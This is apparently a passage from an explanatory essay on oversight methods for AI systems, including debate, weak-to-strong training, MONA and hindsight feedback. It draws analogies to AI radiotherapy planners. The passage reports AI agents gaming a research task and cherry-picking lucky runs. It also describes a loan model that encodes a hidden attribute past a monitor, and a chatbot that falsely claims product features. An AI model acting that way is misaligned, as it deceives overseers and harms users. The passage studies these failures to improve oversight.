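A full debate may not be necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates on programming and logic problems with five pairs of models, in which the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one answer, one independent critique and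 one verdict gave most of the benefit with less computation.

The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the work much less often once they had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critique helps if the critic is better than the judge and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Miao and colleagues had a similar result. In some RadOncGym runs, a second call to the same language model reviewed the proposed weights before each full run of the optimiser. This review gave no clear advantage over the planner working alone, perhaps because the reviewer was no more capable than the planner.

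People don't always verify a critique, either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, and one accepted three of an AI's criticisms as reasonable while admitting he or she had no expertise in the method. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Experts agreed with the planted errors noticeably less than with the correct assessments, so they often sensed something was wrong. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An AI critic's warning about a short target helps only if the oncologist then looks at the scan and changes the contour.

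### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to train a stronger model that doesn't copy them. Researchers test the idea with two AI models:

1. A small model, the teacher, labels a set of examples, with some errors.
2. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. The researchers also train a copy of the student on the true labels, to find out how good it could have been.
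4. They compare all three on new examples.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student with true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 80%, PGR is 0.75. The student can outperform its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from earlier training, and the flawed labels may be enough to indicate which task to apply it to.

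In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on coding (0.47). One method gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. Some agents also gamed the task, including one that found the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.

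These tests may be easier than the real problem. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that its strong and weak models differed only in size, while future systems may also reason and plan differently and might deceive a weak supervisor.

In radiotherapy, the flawed labels would be oncologists' approvals. A planner trained on them might learn what oncologists are trying to achieve without learning their slips, such as a contour that stops a slice too soon. But the denominator of the PGR formula requires true labels, which take years to arrive for late outcomes. Until then, nobody can tell whether the planner has surpassed the oncologists or learned their shared mistakes. Debate, critique and weak-to-strong training all make better use of knowledge that some person or model already has, but none of them adds information about how patients fare.

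### Limits, forecasts and familiar plans

Designers can also change the reward itself, most simply by separating the requirements a planner must always meet from the risks it should keep reducing. The planner could reject any plan that underdoses the target or overdoses the spinal cord, and rank the rest by the predicted risk of each complication. This **hard limit with a graded score** would fix two faults in RadOncGym's measure. The planner could no longer give up target coverage to spare a salivary gland, and it would have a reason to keep lowering a parotid dose that is already under its limit.

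Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit, so someone has to decide in advance which limit to relax. Limits also don't protect regions that aren't on the list.

Another option is to reward the **predicted outcome, with a penalty for uncertainty**. The designers fit the same risk model to many random resamples of past patients. If the models disagree about a plan, it is probably unlike the plans they learned from. The reward is then

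$$-(\hat{p} + k\sigma)$$

where *p̂* is the average predicted risk, *σ* is the spread between the models and *k* sets how cautious the planner should be. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted risk of 19% with a spread of 2 points, and an unusual one has 15% with a spread of 6. With *k* = 0 the unusual plan wins. With *k* = 2 the comparison is 23 against 27, and the familiar plan wins. RadOncGym's fast verifier already works partly like this. It combines 24 models and reports an uncertainty with each estimate, though the agent decides what to do with that information.

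The spread only measures differences between the models' predictions. If all 24 models leave out the dose to the back of the skull, the spread will not reflect the harm a plan does there. A large *k* also discourages the occasional unusual plan that is better.

The reward can also penalize the planner for **distance from plans with known results**. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar penalty, widely used in training language models, that applies when a model drifts too far from a reference version. Dose mimicking in radiotherapy works somewhat like this, but it keeps the planner close to past plans regardless of how those patients fared. A better reference would be plans whose patients did well over five years of follow-up.

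This design gives up the most potential improvement. In the years before DARS, it would have penalised a planner for sparing the throat muscles. It also relies on a good measure of distance, which average organ doses alone don't provide. Its advantage is that the range of acceptable plans can widen as more patients complete their follow-up. The outcome forecasts can improve in the same way, whereas a fixed list of limits doesn't improve with new patient data.

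### Approval in advance or feedback in hindsight

An AI system that works in several steps can use an early step to make a later score easier to earn, for example by drawing a small target that is easy to cover. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to prevent this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise the rewards from then on,

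$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where *γ* is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops the later terms and maximises only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. In radiotherapy, an oncologist would score the contour as a contour, and none of the reward for target coverage would flow back to the step that drew it. The system would then gain nothing from shrinking the target unless the oncologist thought a smaller target was right.

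In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned it but described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. When trained with MONA, the model didn't do this and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

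MONA has two main drawbacks. It can't prevent gaming within a single step, so a planner could still exploit a flawed dose score. It also rules out good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can mostly still catch.

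Human approval is also a flawed reward, because a system can earn it by making people too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore delays the feedback. An evaluator rates a shopping chatbot's advice only after a simulated customer has decided what to buy and another model has worked out what happens next.

They tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. The standard chatbot had learned from ratings given straight after the conversation:

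| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A benefit of 1 means the customer bought the cheapest suitable product, and −1 means the customer bought one that lacked the feature they needed. The immediate ratings hardly differed, so they didn't reveal that one chatbot was much worse.

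Before an oncologist scores a radiotherapy plan, a simulator could forecast its outcomes. It might predict that, of 100 patients like this one, 19 would lose the use of a parotid gland and 12 would have lasting trouble swallowing. This would make the scoring more realistic, but it would help less here than in the shop. The chatbot's customers mostly regretted not knowing facts that were hidden from them but already in the product table, such as a television's resolution. Nobody knows in advance how a patient will fare, so a treatment simulator has to rely on the same dose-response curves as everyone else.

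Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot's words don't affect them, which leaves it no incentive to distort them. But a radiotherapy plan is an input to the treatment simulator, so an optimiser can search for plans whose benefit the simulator overestimates, such as those with a few high-dose sessions if the simulator ignores their extra harm.

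The two methods conflict because MONA requires that approval not depend on what happens after a step, and hindsight training relies on what happens after it. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the rewritten loan applications by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the model went back to encoding nationality. Hindsight seems reasonably safe for a planner that makes one plan from contours a doctor has drawn, because the planner has no earlier step to exploit. If a system draws the contours, makes the plan and replans every day, the case for approval in advance is much stronger. The overseer can still use what it has learned about dose from earlier patients' outcomes, as long as the reward for a step doesn't depend on that step's own results.

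### Checks kept for audit

Developers can keep some measures out of training and use them only to check for problems. For a planner, these might include the dose to regions without criteria, the volume of lung that receives a low dose, or target coverage inside a contour that another doctor has drawn. If the training score keeps improving while these measures get worse, the planner is probably exploiting the score. Kenton and colleagues used true answers this way and found that the model trained without a critic was getting worse while its reward rose.

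The planner gets no training signal from the withheld measures, so its plans may be worse on them than necessary. The audit also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer audits 20 equally good versions, with a random error of 1 point in each result, and releases the one that scores highest. That version will look almost 2 points better than it is. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit results for scoring as often as they liked, and some agents picked whichever random starts happened to score well. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. A hospital or regulator could hold the audit measures and tell the developer only whether a version passed, which would slow this kind of selection but not prevent it.

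An audit also can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. For those, someone has to follow the patients.

### Releasing planners before the outcomes are known

If the full results take five years or more, clinics have to decide whether to use AI planners in the meantime. The strongest argument for releasing them early is that many patients now get no radiotherapy. According to King's College London, about 10% of patients who need it in low-income countries receive it, and about 40% in middle-income countries, largely because skilled staff are scarce. Richard Sullivan, who directs the college's Institute of Cancer Policy, says access for everyone could save more than a million lives a year.

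Flawed planning software can help or harm patients, depending on the treatment they would otherwise have had. Suppose radiotherapy cures 60% of patients with some cancer that is otherwise fatal, and an undetected flaw in the software lowers this to 55%. Among 1,000 patients who would have had no treatment, the software still saves 550. But if it replaces good human plans for 1,000 patients, 50 more of them die.

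This argument applies only where planning limits how many patients can be treated. Software can't replace a missing machine or the staff to run it, and a hospital that already plans treatment for as many patients as its machines can handle would save time but not treat more people.

The argument for waiting is that software repeats its errors. The mistake in North Staffordshire affected 1,045 patients at one hospital over nine years. If 100 hospitals each treated 200 patients a year with a planner that raised the recurrence rate by three percentage points, each year's patients would have 600 extra recurrences. Most of these would take two or three years to appear, and the hospitals would have treated another 40,000 to 60,000 people by then. If every hospital had switched at once, they would also have no comparison group to reveal the problem.

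Staged release lets patients who have no alternative start benefiting now, while limiting the number exposed to an unknown flaw. In hospitals that already have planners, a first stage might enrol 1,000 patients and randomly assign each to the AI or the usual planner. The flaw would then cause about 15 extra recurrences instead of 600. The next stage could begin once the results for acute side effects and dry mouth were in, and a wider release could wait for recurrence results at two or three years.

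But the first stage would probably miss the flaw. If the usual recurrence rate is 35%, a trial with 500 patients in each group can reliably detect an increase of eight or nine percentage points. Detecting an increase of three points takes about 4,000 patients in each group. Early stages therefore protect patients from large errors and limit the number harmed by small ones. The small errors can only show up in the later stages, so someone has to keep the comparison going after the software seems safe.

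The hospitals where the need is greatest often have the least capacity to follow patients for years. If the software is introduced there first, their patients would also bear the risk of a new product that richer countries may later use more safely. Given the numbers above, I think that is still better than making them wait, but it means that whoever pays for the software should also pay for the follow-up.

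### Where the analogy with other AI advice fails

Radiotherapy has four advantages that an AI system giving policy or research advice may lack.

A dose of one gray delivers the same energy per kilogram of tissue today as it did in 1990, so old radiotherapy results remain informative even though machines and drugs have changed. Policy advice is different because people change their behaviour in response to a policy. If many governments or investors follow the same AI system's advice, their actions can change the conditions that made the advice sensible.

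Radiotherapy also has decades of dose-response data. The estimates for the heart vary widely, from 0% to 19% per gray, but most policy questions have no comparable estimates, so evaluators rely on expert opinion. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI models on European executives' decisions, used experts to grade the answers and had an expert's own ideal answer for only 33 of its 413 questions. Those grades are closer to a judgment that a radiotherapy plan is acceptable than to a measured outcome.

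Radiotherapy has many comparable patients, and a hospital network can assign thousands of them to one planner or another. A government can similarly test a job-training scheme in hundreds of towns, where early measures might even support a surrogate index. But a decision about a war, a treaty or a central bank's response to a crisis happens only once, so even after ten years nobody could observe what would have happened on different advice.

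The last advantage is that a conventional dose optimiser has no model of the oncologist who will review its plan. It can exploit a gap in the criteria, but it can't write a reassuring explanation, as a language model can. The loan model, for example, learned to get information past a monitor, and the standard shopping chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Neither had to intend deception, because training rewarded whatever got past the monitor or pleased the evaluator. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to concentrate an automated researcher's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Radiotherapy may be losing this advantage, since some of the newer planners are language models. RadOncGym's agent has little scope to mislead a reviewer, because it can submit only twelve numbers and a request to run the optimiser.

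Research advice varies more than policy advice in how long it takes to check. A proposed proof or short experiment can be checked within hours. Advice on which line of research to pursue for ten years is much more like a radiotherapy plan, since its outcome takes years to appear, but there are not thousands of similar cases to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers on completed projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. This provides many scored cases without waiting years for outcomes, just as old news events can be used to train a forecaster. It works less well for judging whether a new AI system is safe, because the completed projects all concern weaker systems.
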